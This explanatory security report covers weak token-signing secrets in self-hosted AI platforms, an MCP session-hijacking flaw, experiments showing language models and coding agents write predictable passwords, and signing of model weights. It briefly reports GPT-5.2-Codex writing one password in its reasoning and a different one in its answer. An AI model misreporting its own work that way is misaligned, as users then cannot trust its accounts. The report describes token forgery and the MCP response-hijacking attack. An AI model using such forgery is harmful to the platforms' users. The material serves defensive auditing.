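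Open WebUI is a chat interface that organisations host themselves. Its code from March 2026 makes each API key from `sk-` and a version-4 UUID without its hyphens. *API Keys*, in Open WebUI's current documentation, describes the result as 32 hexadecimal characters, which would suggest 128 random bits, but a version-4 UUID has only 122. A customer could also see this in the key itself, because the 13th character after the prefix is always 4 and the 17th is always 8, 9, a or b. Python takes these UUIDs from the operating system's random number generator, so they are adequate secrets, though a UUID library in another language might use a weaker source. Each account has one key, which never expires, so theft is a much bigger worry than guessing.

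### Why a default signing secret lets strangers in

Open WebUI also issues signed tokens when users log in. It signs them with HS256, a method that uses one secret both to sign and to check:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret, header + "." + claims)

HMAC-SHA256 is a hash function with a secret mixed in. Everything rests on that secret, and the most common serious fault in the code of AI platforms is a secret that anyone can look up. It happens like this:

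1. The program looks for its token-signing secret in a setting, usually an environment variable, which the operator sets outside the code.
2. If the operator has not set it, the program uses a fallback string from its source code, often without a warning.
3. The source code is public, so anyone can read the string.
4. When a token arrives, the program recomputes the signature from the token's header and claims, and accepts the token if the two signatures match. A match proves that whoever made the token knew the secret. Normally only the service does, but now everyone does.
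5. The program reads the user's identity from the claims. A stranger who made the token also wrote its claims, and can have named any user, including an administrator.

Anyone who knows the default secret can forge a token without a password or an account, and the program keeps no list of issued tokens that would expose the forgery. If one installation in ten keeps the default, the min-entropy of the secret is −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits, even if the rest use 256 random bits.

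### Four platforms with weak signing secrets

Researchers reported this fault or a similar one in four AI platforms in 2026. Each case has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly reported flaw.

| Platform | Signing secret | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowise (CVE-2026-56271) | `auth_token` and `refresh_token` by default | 3.0.13 and earlier | 3.1.0 |
| PraisonAI Platform (CVE-2026-47410) | `dev-secret-change-me` by default | Before 0.1.4 | 0.1.4 |
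| Crawl4AI (CVE-2026-56265) | `mysecret` by default | Before 0.8.7 | 0.8.7 |
| lollms (CVE-2026-1114) | Weak enough to guess offline | Before 2.2.0 | 2.2.0 |

Flowise is a tool for building AI agents out of ready-made blocks. An automated code scan by Kolega.dev found insecure defaults in how it signs tokens, and OSV's *GHSA-cc4f-hjpj-g9p8* (2026) reproduces the report. Flowise issues a short-lived access token and a refresh token, which the user's program uses to get the next access token. If the operator set only the access token's secret, Flowise signed both kinds of token with it. The example settings file also contained weak placeholder values, so an operator who copied it unchanged would have set every variable but used publicly known secrets. Kolega.dev recommended that Flowise not start unless the operator explicitly sets the secrets, each with at least 256 random bits.

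Severity ratings for the Flowise flaw differ widely. GitHub's reviewers gave it 5.6 out of 10, assuming the attacker already has local access and high privileges. VulnCheck's *Flowise* (2026), the official CVE record, rates it 9.8 on the same scale, or 9.3 on a newer one, assuming the attacker connects over the network without an account. The second assumption fits the flaw better, because anyone who can reach the server can present a token. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to its assessment in the same record.

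Another Flowise fallback secret, `Secre$t`, was much less harmful because it was used only to encrypt the user and workspace numbers inside tokens. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-56269* (2026), someone who knew it could read and alter those numbers but would not gain access that way, because Flowise checks the token's signature separately. An auditor who finds a fixed string in code therefore has to trace how the program uses it.

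PraisonAI Platform, which manages teams of AI agents, had a safety check against its default secret. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-47410* (2026), the check ran only if the operator had changed the variable `PLATFORM_ENV` from its default value, `dev`.

| Signing secret | `PLATFORM_ENV` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set by the operator | Any value | The operator's secret signs tokens |
| Missing | Set to a value other than `dev` | The safety check stops the default |
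| Missing | `dev`, or missing | The public default signs tokens |

An operator who set nothing therefore got the last row. The check protected only operators who had declared that they were not in development, and those who forget one setting are likely to forget the other. GCVE's *CVE-2026-47410* (2026), a fuller record of the flaw, notes that a public demonstration exists.

Crawl4AI collects web pages and converts them into text for language models. *CVE-2026-56265 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, places the fault in Crawl4AI's Docker API server, the packaged version that other programs call over a network. Averlon's *GHSA-365w-hqf6-vxfg* reproduces the maintainers' advisory, which describes the fix. Crawl4AI no longer has a default secret, rejects weak or short secrets at start-up, and generates a temporary secret if it needs one and none is set. With a temporary secret,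 users' tokens stop working when the server restarts, which is inconvenient but safe. The advisory tells operators who choose their own secret to use at least 32 characters. Length is only a rough guide to strength, since 32 random letters and digits have about 190 bits of entropy, while the letter *a* typed 32 times has practically none.

A strong signing secret would not have been enough to protect the next release of Crawl4AI. NVD's *CVE-2026-56259 Detail* describes a separate flaw, present in all versions before 0.8.8, that let strangers read the server's environment variables, including the signing secret. Upgrading fixes the flaw, but a copied secret stays valid until the operator replaces it.

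GCVE's *CVE-2026-1114* (2026) reports that lollms, another platform for running language models, used a signing secret so weak that an attacker could guess it offline and then forge administrators' tokens. The attack did not depend on a published string. A secret of eight random lower-case letters, for example, has 26⁸ or about 209 billion possible values, and a machine that tries a billion a second can try them all in three and a half minutes.

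### Open WebUI's disputed Windows script

A reviewer can establish what a line of code does and still disagree with the developers about whether it matters. Open WebUI once had a default signing secret too, `t0p-s3cr3t`, which its *Environment Variable Configuration* listed for installations outside Docker. In March 2026 the vulnerability database VulDB published CVE-2025-15603, based on a report that covered both this default and how a Windows start-up script generated a secret when the operator had not set one.

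Open WebUI's reply, *CVE-2025-15603* (2026), argues that only someone who started the server in an unsupported way would have got the default secret, `t0p-s3cr3t`, because every supported way sets or generates a secret before loading the code that contained the default. The developers have since removed the default, and the program now stops with an error if authentication is on and the secret is missing.

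The Windows script is a more serious concern. In version 0.6.16 it joined twelve numbers from `%RANDOM%`, a Windows feature that returns a value from 0 to 32,767. The generator takes its seed from the clock, and the developers acknowledge that an attacker needs only the second at which the script first ran. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so someone who knows the year has less than 25 bits to search, compared with 12 × 15 = 180 bits if the twelve values were random and independent.

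| How Open WebUI got its signing secret | Apparent entropy | Realistic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Windows script, version 0.6.16 | 180 bits | Under 25 bits if the attacker knows the year |
| `open-webui serve`, before version 0.12.0 | 96 bits | Up to 96 bits, from a generator not designed for secrets |

The `open-webui serve` command is the better of the two. Older versions of Open WebUI built the secret from 12 bytes produced by Python's `random` module, which is seeded from the operating system's entropy. The module is not a secure generator, but outsiders saw only signatures made with the secret, not the generator's output. Trying all 2⁹⁶ values at 10¹⁵ a second would take 2.5 million years. Since version 0.12.0, the command has used the `secrets` module.

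Open WebUI's developers consider the Windows secret adequate for typical installations. They point out that the script generates a secret at most once per machine, and that a forger would need to recover the exact second and have network access to test forgeries. The need for network access is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because any user with a login token can test guesses offline. VulDB withdrew the CVE on 18 June 2026, but its notice quotes the developers on the unreachable default and does not discuss the quality of the script's random numbers. GitHub staff had separately declined to mark the entry as reviewed because they doubted its validity.

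The developers may well be right that few installations are affected. Affected installations have a guessable secret, and replacing it only requires users to log in again. Upgrading does not replace the secret, because the program saves it in a file called `.webui_secret_key` and reads it again at every start. An auditor should therefore ask how and when the operator created that file, as well as which version is running.

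### A session identifier taken from memory

Other platforms mistakenly use a number that was never meant to be secret. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server can give each connection a session identifier to match requests to clients. *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025), from the software company JFrog, examined oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP to the C++ web framework Oat++. The oatpp-mcp function that generated the identifier returned the memory address of the session object.

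An address is unique only while the object exists. When a session ends, the program frees its memory, and the allocator, which assigns memory, often gives the same address to the next session of the same size. One client's identifier can therefore be reused for another client. Addresses also have limited randomness. On an ordinary 64-bit Linux computer, programs can use 47 bits of address, and objects start at multiples of 16, so even an allocator that chose addresses at random could supply at most 43 bits of randomness.

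According to JFrog, MCP's newer method of communicating over the web requires identifiers to be unique and cryptographically secure. The older method, which oatpp-mcp used, did not explicitly require uniqueness. JFrog treats the rule as essential for both, because a server that recognises clients by identifier will accept requests from anyone who has one. In JFrog's demonstration, a user asked Claude to find an image-processing package, and Claude recommended one the attacker had chosen. Claude was working normally, but the server had sent it the answer to someone else's request.

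The attack requires network access to a server that uses the older method. JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001494691* (October 2025) rated the flaw 6.8, listed all versions as affected and offered no mitigation. As a fix, JFrog recommends drawing at least 128 bits from a secure generator for each identifier and making sessions expire. It also advises client programs to reject messages that do not answer a request they made, which would limit the damage if an identifier leaked in some other way.

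An outsider could have found this fault, unlike most in this section, by counting repeats, because the identifiers recur after a handful of sessions. Reading the function is still quicker and shows why they recur.

### What a reviewer cannot see

One line of LiteLLM's published code shows that it requests 128 random bits, which no test on finished keys could confirm. A reviewer can also search the code for fallback strings, whether a developer or a coding agent wrote them.

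`secrets.token_urlsafe(16)` gets its randomness from the operating system's generator, so a review of LiteLLM's code would not reveal that a server's generator was badly seeded. The code an operator installed may also differ from the code in the public repository, as happened when attackers compromised LiteLLM's published package.

Settings are a bigger obstacle, because operators choose them and rarely publish them. Anyone can read Flowise's fallback, but only the operator knows whether an installation relied on it. The sample configuration in LiteLLM's *Enterprise Features* sets the master key, which an administrator uses to create all other keys, to `sk-1234`. If an operator kept that value, the staff would have 128-bit keys, but a stranger could copy the administrator's key from the manual. Similarly, Open WebUI can withdraw a login token before it expires only if the operator has connected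 it to Redis, a separate database where it lists withdrawn tokens.

The operator can resolve these doubts in a few minutes by checking the version, the environment variables and the date of any saved secret file. Customers of a closed service such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's cannot inspect the code or the settings. Outside reviewers can if the company agrees, as Meta did for WhatsApp's Private Processing. A reviewer with such access to an AI provider should ask for the function that creates API keys, the configuration of the servers that run it, and the origin of the token-signing secret.

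## Experiments on secrets written by language models

A reviewer who finds the line of code that calls a secure generator can work out how strong a key is. When a language model writes the key as text, there is no such line. This can happen when a user asks a chatbot for a password, or when a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands) needs a database password and writes one into the settings. The result looks random, but the model picked each character because it was likely to come next.

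### Why a model repeats itself

A language model writes in pieces called tokens, which in a password are often single characters. For each position it computes a score *z* for every possible token. The software then draws a token at random, with

probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*)

where *T* is a setting called temperature. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. The draw does use a random generator, but it adds almost no entropy if one token has nearly all the probability. A secure generator with an alphabet of 70 characters gives each one a probability of 1/70. Training pushes a model the other way, towards a few likely continuations.

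Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls, which gives a min-entropy of 0.36 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for a uniform choice. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of the calls. They also compared three families of models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. In all three, the tuned model's answers matched the requested probabilities less closely.

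Raising the temperature does not solve this. In some of these tests the leading token's score was more than 14 points above the next one's. Getting a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 requires e^(14/*T*) = 7/3, or a temperature of about 16.5. OpenAI's maximum is 2, at which the leading token is still about 1,100 times as likely as the next one.

Other models have the same weakness to different degrees. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. When each number was requested separately, ten of the models passed on none of the distributions. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that the language of the request greatly affects the results. When asked for a whole number from −10 to 10, Kimi-K2.5 spread its answers almost evenly in English but gave the same answer every time in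 Chinese.

### Irregular's fifty passwords

The security company Irregular published the best-known experiment on passwords, *Vibe Password Generation*, in February 2026. Irregular sent each model the request "Please generate a password" 50 times, each in a new conversation, at a temperature of 0.7.

| Model | Different passwords in 50 requests | How they began |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 26 began with `G7$kL9#m` |
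| GPT-5.2 (first password in each reply) | 49 | 44 began with `v` |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 41 began with `K` or `k` |

Claude wrote `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` for 18 of its 50 passwords. Anyone who saw only one of the passwords would have had little reason for suspicion. Several strength meters, including the one in the password manager KeePass, rated one at about 100 bits of entropy because they assess the string without accounting for how it was generated. None of the 50 passwords repeated a character, whereas only about 16% of random 16-character strings drawn from a 70-character alphabet have no repeats.

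Output tests usually fail to expose a weak generator, but they work well on secrets written by language models. Claude's 50 passwords form 1,225 pairs, of which 156 matched. One password appeared 18 times, which accounts for 153 of the matches, and three others appeared twice, adding one match each. Drawing 50 passwords at random from a pool of only eight would give about as many matches.

The favourite password appeared in 36% of the runs, so the min-entropy is −log₂ 0.36, or about 1.5 bits. An attacker who knew the model and the request would be right on the first guess about one time in three. Fifty runs is a small sample, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%, which corresponds to between two bits and one. The formula that NIST uses for the most common value of an entropy source adds a larger margin:

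−log₂ (0.36 + 2.576 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 49)) = 0.9 bits

### Irregular's entropy estimates

Irregular itself gave a much higher figure for Claude, about 27 bits, compared with 98 for a random 16-character password. It calculated the Shannon entropy of each position from how often each character appeared there, then added the results. The first position had 2.08 bits, compared with 6.13 if all 70 characters were equally likely.

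Shannon entropy is an average, so it understates the danger from one very common password. The addition causes a second problem, because it assumes that the characters are independent. Suppose a generator writes AB half the time and CD the other half. Each position has one bit of entropy, and the sum is two bits, but the generator has only two possible outputs and so only one bit. In general, for *n* characters,

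H(X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ)

and the two sides are equal only if the characters are independent. Claude's are far from independent. All 26 passwords that began with `G` continued with the same seven characters, so the `G` settled the next seven positions, yet the sum counts uncertainty in each of them.

Applying Shannon's formula to whole passwords avoids this error but introduces another, because 50 observations can yield at most log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, however good the generator is. Claude's 50 passwords give 4.0 bits, and the true Shannon entropy is probably between 4.0 and 27 bits.

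Irregular could estimate the entropy of GPT-5.2's passwords from the model's own probabilities, because OpenAI will return the five most likely candidates for each token. In one 20-character password, the first character had a 46% chance of being `v` and the 15th had a 99.7% chance of being `2`. The password's estimated entropy was about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random string.

This method accounts for the dependence between characters, because the model computes each set of probabilities from the characters already written. But the figure comes from a single password, whereas the entropy is an average over all the passwords the model could write. Irregular also treated all candidates outside the top five as one, which lowers the total somewhat.

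The repeat in the GPT-5.2 sample suggests that 20 bits is too high a figure for an auditor to rely on. If the model chose evenly among 2²⁰ passwords, the chance of any repeat in 50 would be about one in 860. One repeat could be luck, but more likely a few passwords are much more common than the average suggests.

Irregular also tested Claude at different temperatures. Its most common password appeared in all ten runs at 0 and in two of ten at 1.0, the highest setting Anthropic allows. Ten runs are too few to tell whether 1.0 is slightly better than 0.7, but a secure generator would not have produced that password even once.

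### Larger tests by Kaspersky and GitGuardian

Kaspersky (2025) had already warned about AI-generated passwords in April, after its researcher Alexey Antonov generated 1,000 of them with ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek. According to his strength-testing program, 88% of DeepSeek's passwords, 87% of Llama's and 33% of ChatGPT's were too weak to withstand a sophisticated attacker. Some were ordinary words with characters swapped, such as `B@n@n@7` from DeepSeek and `P@ssw0rd1` from Llama (FutureCIO, *Kaspersky warns against AI password generation*).

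Kaspersky sells a password manager, so it has a commercial interest in these results, and its program does not measure entropy. ChatGPT's better score is weak reassurance, since the strings that Irregular collected also scored well on strength meters.

GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, extended Irregular's work to 40 models from 11 providers. It collected 200 passwords from each model, or 8,000 in all. Llama 3.3 70B put the same six characters, `Gx#8dL`, in 96% of its passwords. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated itself the most.

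| What the company counted | Irregular, 50 per model | GitGuardian, 200 per model |
|---|---|---|
| Different passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 | 60% | 35% |
| Claude Opus passwords that began with a capital letter | 60% | None |
| GPT-5.2 passwords that contained `vQ7!mZ` | 42% | 6% |

The share of distinct passwords normally falls as a sample grows. The other two gaps are too large to be explained by sample size or chance, so the companies probably used different requests or settings. A model's most common passwords can evidently change with its instructions, so an attacker would need samples collected under similar conditions. The 36% figure for Claude's most common password is therefore specific to one set-up.

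The GPT-5 models gave 200 different passwords each, but this is only weak evidence that the passwords are hard to guess. Two hundred passwords form 19,900 pairs, and finding no match among them rules out, with 95% confidence, only pools of fewer than about 6,600 passwords (less than 13 bits).

### Recognising a model's passwords

Since the patterns are so strong, GitGuardian tried to work out from a password which model had written it. It used Markov chains, simple models that predict each character from the one before. A chain rates a string of *n* characters as

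P(c₁) × P(c₂ | c₁) × … × P(cₙ | cₙ₋₁)

where the probabilities come from counting pairs of neighbouring characters in a training set. A chain trained on the Claude passwords that Irregular collected would give `7` a high probability after `G`, while in a random string from 70 characters it is 1/70. GitGuardian trained one chain for each selected model, one for each provider or model family, and one on everything. In a test on fresh passwords, the chains named the right model 55% of the time and the right provider 65% of the time. Blind guessing among 40 models would succeed 2.5% of the time.

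GitGuardian then ran the chains on 34 million passwords it had seen on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It kept a password only if confidence from the chains was above 75% for a model and a provider, and the password fit the general chain well. About 28,000 passwords qualified, or one in 1,200. GitGuardian attributed 7,951 of them to Anthropic's models, 6,643 to Alibaba's Qwen and 3,184 to Google's models.

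That total is sensitive to small errors. If the chains wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the other passwords, false alarms would make up about 17,000 of the 28,000. The chains could also miss many real cases, because they were trained on passwords that models wrote on request, and an agent filling in a settings file may write in a different style. GitGuardian left out xAI's models because those models wrote strings such as `P@ssw0rdS3cur3!2023`, which are too similar to weak human passwords. The count by provider is even less reliable, because the chains named the wrong provider about a third of the time in the test.

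GitGuardian concluded that the problem is "not widespread", even though it sells a tool for catching such secrets. The 28,000 include application keys and encryption keys as well as passwords, and about 1,800 `.env` settings files contained at least one. Among 8,700 code changes with a password attributed to Anthropic, 41 named Claude as a co-author. That label is optional, so 41 is the minimum number that Claude helped write.

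An auditor who finds a match has reason to ask where the secret came from, and to replace it if nobody knows. A password that matches no chain could still come from a model or a request that the chains did not cover.

### Stock secrets in generated programs

In one example that Irregular collected, a coding agent wrote a small web service that checks an API key on each request and defaults to `sk-metrics-4f8a9c2e1b7d3f6a0e5c8b9d` if the operator sets no other. The 24 characters after the prefix would have 96 bits of entropy if they were random hexadecimal. But they alternate strictly between digits and letters, which a random string would do about one time in 18 million. Anyone who reads the code also knows the default key, the same fault found in Flowise and PraisonAI.

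Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) measured how often this happens in whole programs. Invicti, which sells a website security scanner, asked a range of models for production-ready web applications and collected 20,656 of them. It found the string `supersecretkey` somewhere in 1,182, or 5.7%. If each of those applications used it to sign tokens, the min-entropy of a signing secret in the collection would be at most 4.1 bits. Each model also tended to repeat its own set of secrets. GPT-5's most common token-signing secret was `supersecretjwt`, and Invicti used it to turn an ordinary customer's token into an administrator's in an ordering application GPT-5 had written.

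These were unedited test programs, and some developers would replace the secrets before putting the programs online. Apart from the secrets, Invicti found the code from large models much better than that of early assistants, with few of the classic flaws it had expected. SecurityWeek reported a similar pattern from a review of AI-built applications by the security firm Xint. Hard-coded or default secrets made up 11 of its 23 critical findings, although Xint thought AI-written code was improving.

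### Weak random functions in generated code

A model can also write a program that generates keys when it runs. The strength of those keys depends on the program's source of randomness. Python's `secrets` and Java's `SecureRandom` are suitable, but Python's `random` and Java's `Random` are not.

In *WildCode Revisited* (2025), Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues looked for this mistake in real conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Of the conversations with code, 3,032 involved random numbers. An automated search followed by a manual review found 17 cases of a weak function in a task that needed a secure one, such as creating a password. That is about one conversation in 180, but many of the others were presumably games or simulations, where a weak function does no harm. The rate among programs that create secrets, which the study does not give, must be higher. Fifteen of the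 17 cases were in Java, which accounted for only 150 of the roughly 3,400 pieces of code that used random numbers. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the result may not apply to current models.

Newer studies cover cryptographic mistakes in general. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 200 programming requests and collected 30 programs for each. The requests covered ten kinds of mistake, including weak random functions, fixed keys and hard-coded passwords. Depending on the model, 46% to 64% of the programs avoided the mistake being tested. These rates do not apply to ordinary programs because the requests targeted decisions that models often get wrong. The rates also combine results for weak random functions with those for unrelated faults such as outdated hash functions.

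Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, tested whether better instructions reduce security flaws in the programs models write. They wrote 150 tasks in three versions, one with bad security advice, one neutral and one with explicit security requirements. Across seven models, the explicit requirements reduced some flaws but did not reliably remove them. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the programs, and experts who checked a sample found it was right about 86% of the time. The main measure is the share of programs with at least one flaw of any kind, so it cannot show how often the generator was at fault.

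None of the three reports how often leading models currently choose a weak generator for a credential. An auditor can usually tell whether a particular program uses one by reading the code, and should also check for a fixed seed. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that strong models can produce fairly good random numbers by writing and running code, but noted that such code commonly sets the seed to a fixed value. A key generator written that way would produce the same keys in every installation.

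### Whether coding agents call a generator

An agent that can run commands can generate a password with `openssl rand`, which prints bytes from OpenSSL's secure generator, instead of inventing one. In Irregular's tests, whether agents did this depended on the model and on a single word in the request.

| Agent | Asked to "generate" a password | Asked to "suggest" a password |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | Usually wrote one itself | Not reported |
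| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Usually called a generator | Wrote one itself |
| Gemini CLI, mostly with Gemini 3 Flash | Usually called a generator | Wrote one itself |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | Sometimes called a generator, sometimes wrote one itself | Not reported |

Larger tasks showed the same sensitivity. When Irregular asked some agents to "set up a secure MariaDB server" (MariaDB is a database program), the password often came from a proper generator. When it left out the word "secure" and then asked for a main user account, the agent sometimes wrote the password itself. In that case, the user had not mentioned a password and might not know one existed. OpenAI's Atlas browser also wrote its own password when it registered an account on a website.

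Irregular described these results as tendencies and gave no counts, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from them. The change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 suggests that Anthropic's agent improved, at least for the simplest request. Searches found no repeat of either company's password experiment on models released since mid-2026. It is still unclear whether the newest agents call a generator by default, and whether they still do when a password is a minor part of a larger job.

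An organisation can test its own agent with its usual instructions and typical tasks. The agent's command log is better evidence than the password, because it shows whether a generator ran. The tester should also check that the password in the settings file is the one the generator printed, since the model has to copy it. Irregular saw GPT-5.2-Codex write one password in its reasoning and a different one in its answer. Even a correctly copied password has passed through the conversation and perhaps a log, so it is safer for a script to generate and store the secret without showing it to the model. Irregular also recommends technical controls that block or replace passwords written by agents, and treats written instructions to the agent as a secondary measure.

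## How model weights are signed and what the record shows

Nobody needs to type, copy or send a private model-signing key, so a publisher can leave its creation entirely to a program or a device. Outsiders can examine the signatures it makes, the matching public key and sometimes an entry in a public log. How much these reveal about the private key depends on the kind of key the publisher chose.

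### From files to signature

A published model is usually a folder. It holds several large files of weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model reads. If a publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from two versions, and every signature would still check out. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, avoids this by signing the folder as one unit. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, signing takes four steps:

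1. The signing program computes a hash of every file, for example with SHA-256.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model's own files do not change.

A user's program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. If an attacker has changed one byte of a weights file, that file's hash no longer matches. If the attacker also updates the hash in the manifest, the signature check fails.

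Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the three layers of the signature file. The innermost is the manifest, written in in-toto, a standard format for claims about software. An envelope holds the manifest and the signature. The outer layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds what a verifier needs, such as a public key or a chain of certificates. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the description of the project's signing tool, the bundle is stored as JSON, a plain-text format, so an auditor can open it and see what kind of key the publisher used.

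Hashing takes time, which tempts people to skip the check. OpenSSF recommends checking a model when it reaches a model hub, when someone deploys it and when it serves as the starting point for another model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports hashing times of up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and is small by current standards. Gan and Ghodsi's system hashes on graphics chips, up to 269 times as fast as their baseline on an ordinary processor. But to sign there, it copies the private key into the graphics chip's memory, so the key can't be kept in a hardware security module. A publisher could avoid this by hashing on the graphics chip and sending only the hash to the module for signing.

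A valid signature means that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. It does not show that the model is safe, because a model trained on poisoned data can also have a valid signature.

### Long-lived signing keys

The simplest way to sign model weights is with a bare key pair, which a program on the publisher's machine generates. The publisher then posts the public key. The signature contains no information about the machine, its random number generator or how many copies of the private key exist. An outsider can check the public key against lists of known weak keys and look for repeated nonces in the signatures, though a repeat is unlikely to turn up in only a few signatures. If a thief copies the private key, there is no record where anyone could notice the thief's signatures.

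A self-signed certificate adds a name and expiry date to the public key. The key holder writes both, so anyone can make a certificate that names any company. As with a bare key, the user still has to get the certificate from a trustworthy source.

When a company signs a model using a certificate, either a commercial certificate authority or another department of the company vouches for the name on the certificate. Commercial authorities have to pass outside audits, and some require proof that the key is in a hardware module. An internal authority sets its own rules, which outsiders seldom see.

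OMS tools can also sign with a key held in a hardware security module, through the standard PKCS #11 interface. The signature looks the same as one made with a key stored in an ordinary file. To prove that the key is in a module, the publisher has to post the module's attestation beside the public key.

### Keyless signing

In its *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore recommends keyless signing as the default for every pipeline that produces models. Sigstore's *Security model* describes the process:

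1. The signing program generates a key pair in memory and never writes the private half to disk.
2. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub or Google. An automated training pipeline can present a token for its own identity instead.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the login and issues a short-lived certificate containing the public key, the identity and the provider's name. Fulcio must also enter the certificate in a public log.
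4. The program signs the manifest before the certificate expires.
5. The program enters the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures, which records the time.

To check a model, the user names the identity and the identity provider that should have signed it. The program confirms that the certificate matches them, that it leads back to the trust root from Sigstore's streamed key ceremony, and that Rekor recorded the signature while the certificate was valid. The user has to know the right identity in advance, because a stranger can sign altered weights under their own login and the signature will be valid for that login.

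Fulcio and Rekor never handle the private key, so neither can check whether it came from a good generator. A weak generator does less damage here than it would with a long-lived key. Someone who works out the private key a month later cannot use it, because Rekor would record any new signature as made after the certificate expired. An attacker with a precomputed table of the possible keys might be able to sign before the certificate expires, but the forgery would then appear in the public log.

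An auditor can also search the large set of public keys in Fulcio's log for repeats. If 100,000 of the certificates came from machines with 32-bit seeds, the expected number of matches would be about 1.2 (100,000² / 2³³). The search would almost certainly miss a single publisher with a faulty generator and a few dozen releases.

### How a publisher can watch the log

Rekor's log is append-only, and its structure lets anyone check this. Suppose it has eight entries. Rekor hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. Rekor signs that final hash, the tree head, with a timestamp. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, Rekor supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The verifier combines these with its own hash of entry 3, and the result should match the signed tree head. For a log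 of a billion entries, the proof needs only 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. If the operator altered an old entry, the tree head would change, and anyone who had kept the earlier signed tree head could prove the alteration.

Rekor's structure protects the order of entries better than their exact times. Sigstore acknowledges that Rekor's operator could fairly easily fake a timestamp within a short window.

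A publisher can find signatures it did not make by regularly searching the log for its own identity and comparing each entry with its releases. Suppose a company released one model, on 1 June, but finds entries dated 1 June and 9 June. Either a colleague signed something without recording it, someone took over the login, or Fulcio issued a certificate it should not have. The hashes in the second signature identify the files, which helps the company look for copies. *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, an older description of the signing tool, recommends this monitoring and mentions a program for it that Sigstore was developing. Fulcio does not monitor the log for its users, so a false entry may go undetected if nobody else does.

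The log exposes a rogue insider only after they have released a model in the company's name, although Sigstore presents it as a way to stop such releases. Anyone who downloads an altered model before the company notices will see a valid signature.

Outsiders can run the same search on a public log, so an auditor can count a publisher's signatures and ask about each one. OMS also allows private Sigstore installations, whose logs outsiders can read only with the owner's permission. A public log permanently shows the signer's identity, which gives companies a reason to sign with a pipeline's identity rather than an employee's.

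| Signing key | What an outsider can check about its creation | About its custody | About its misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key or self-signed certificate | Known faults in the public key | Nothing | Nothing, unless a forged model turns up |
| Company or commercial certificate | The same, plus any published audit or ceremony report | The authority's rules, if public | Notices of withdrawn certificates, if the authority publishes them |
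| Key in a hardware module | The same, plus an attestation if the publisher posts it | Whether the key can leave the module, from the attestation | Nothing; a thief with access to the module can sign |
| Keyless | Repeated keys in the public log | No long-lived key to guard, but the login's security is invisible | Every signature that a verifier would accept, if the log is public |

### NVIDIA's signed models

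According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used OMS to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It signs each version just before publishing it, and signed models carry a badge in the catalogue.

NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how a user can check a model instead of relying on the badge. The user finds the exact version, downloads the model and its signature with NVIDIA's command-line tool, and fetches a certificate from an address on NVIDIA's servers. The open-source `model_signing` program then compares all three. The signature file's `.sigstore` extension refers only to the bundle format. The command checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificate and requires no login identity, so this is not the keyless procedure. The instructions do not include a search of a public log.

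The model, the signature and the certificate all come from NVIDIA. The check would detect a change to the stored model alone, but not if the attacker could also replace the signature and the certificate. A user can reduce this risk by saving the certificate on the first download and comparing it with a copy that a colleague obtained at another time or over another network.

The signature is more valuable once a model has left NVIDIA's servers. In *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, Kalu and Davis (2025) argue that a hub's protections do not extend to files that pass through mirrors, company caches or offline transfers. A hospital that carries a model into an isolated network on a disk can still verify the signature there with its saved certificate. Ordinary checksums would not help if someone could alter both the files and the checksums.

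A successful signature check shows that NVIDIA published the files, but it doesn't verify the model's origin. NVIDIA's worked example is a version of Llama, which Meta created, so a user would need a signature from Meta to confirm that the files match what Meta released.

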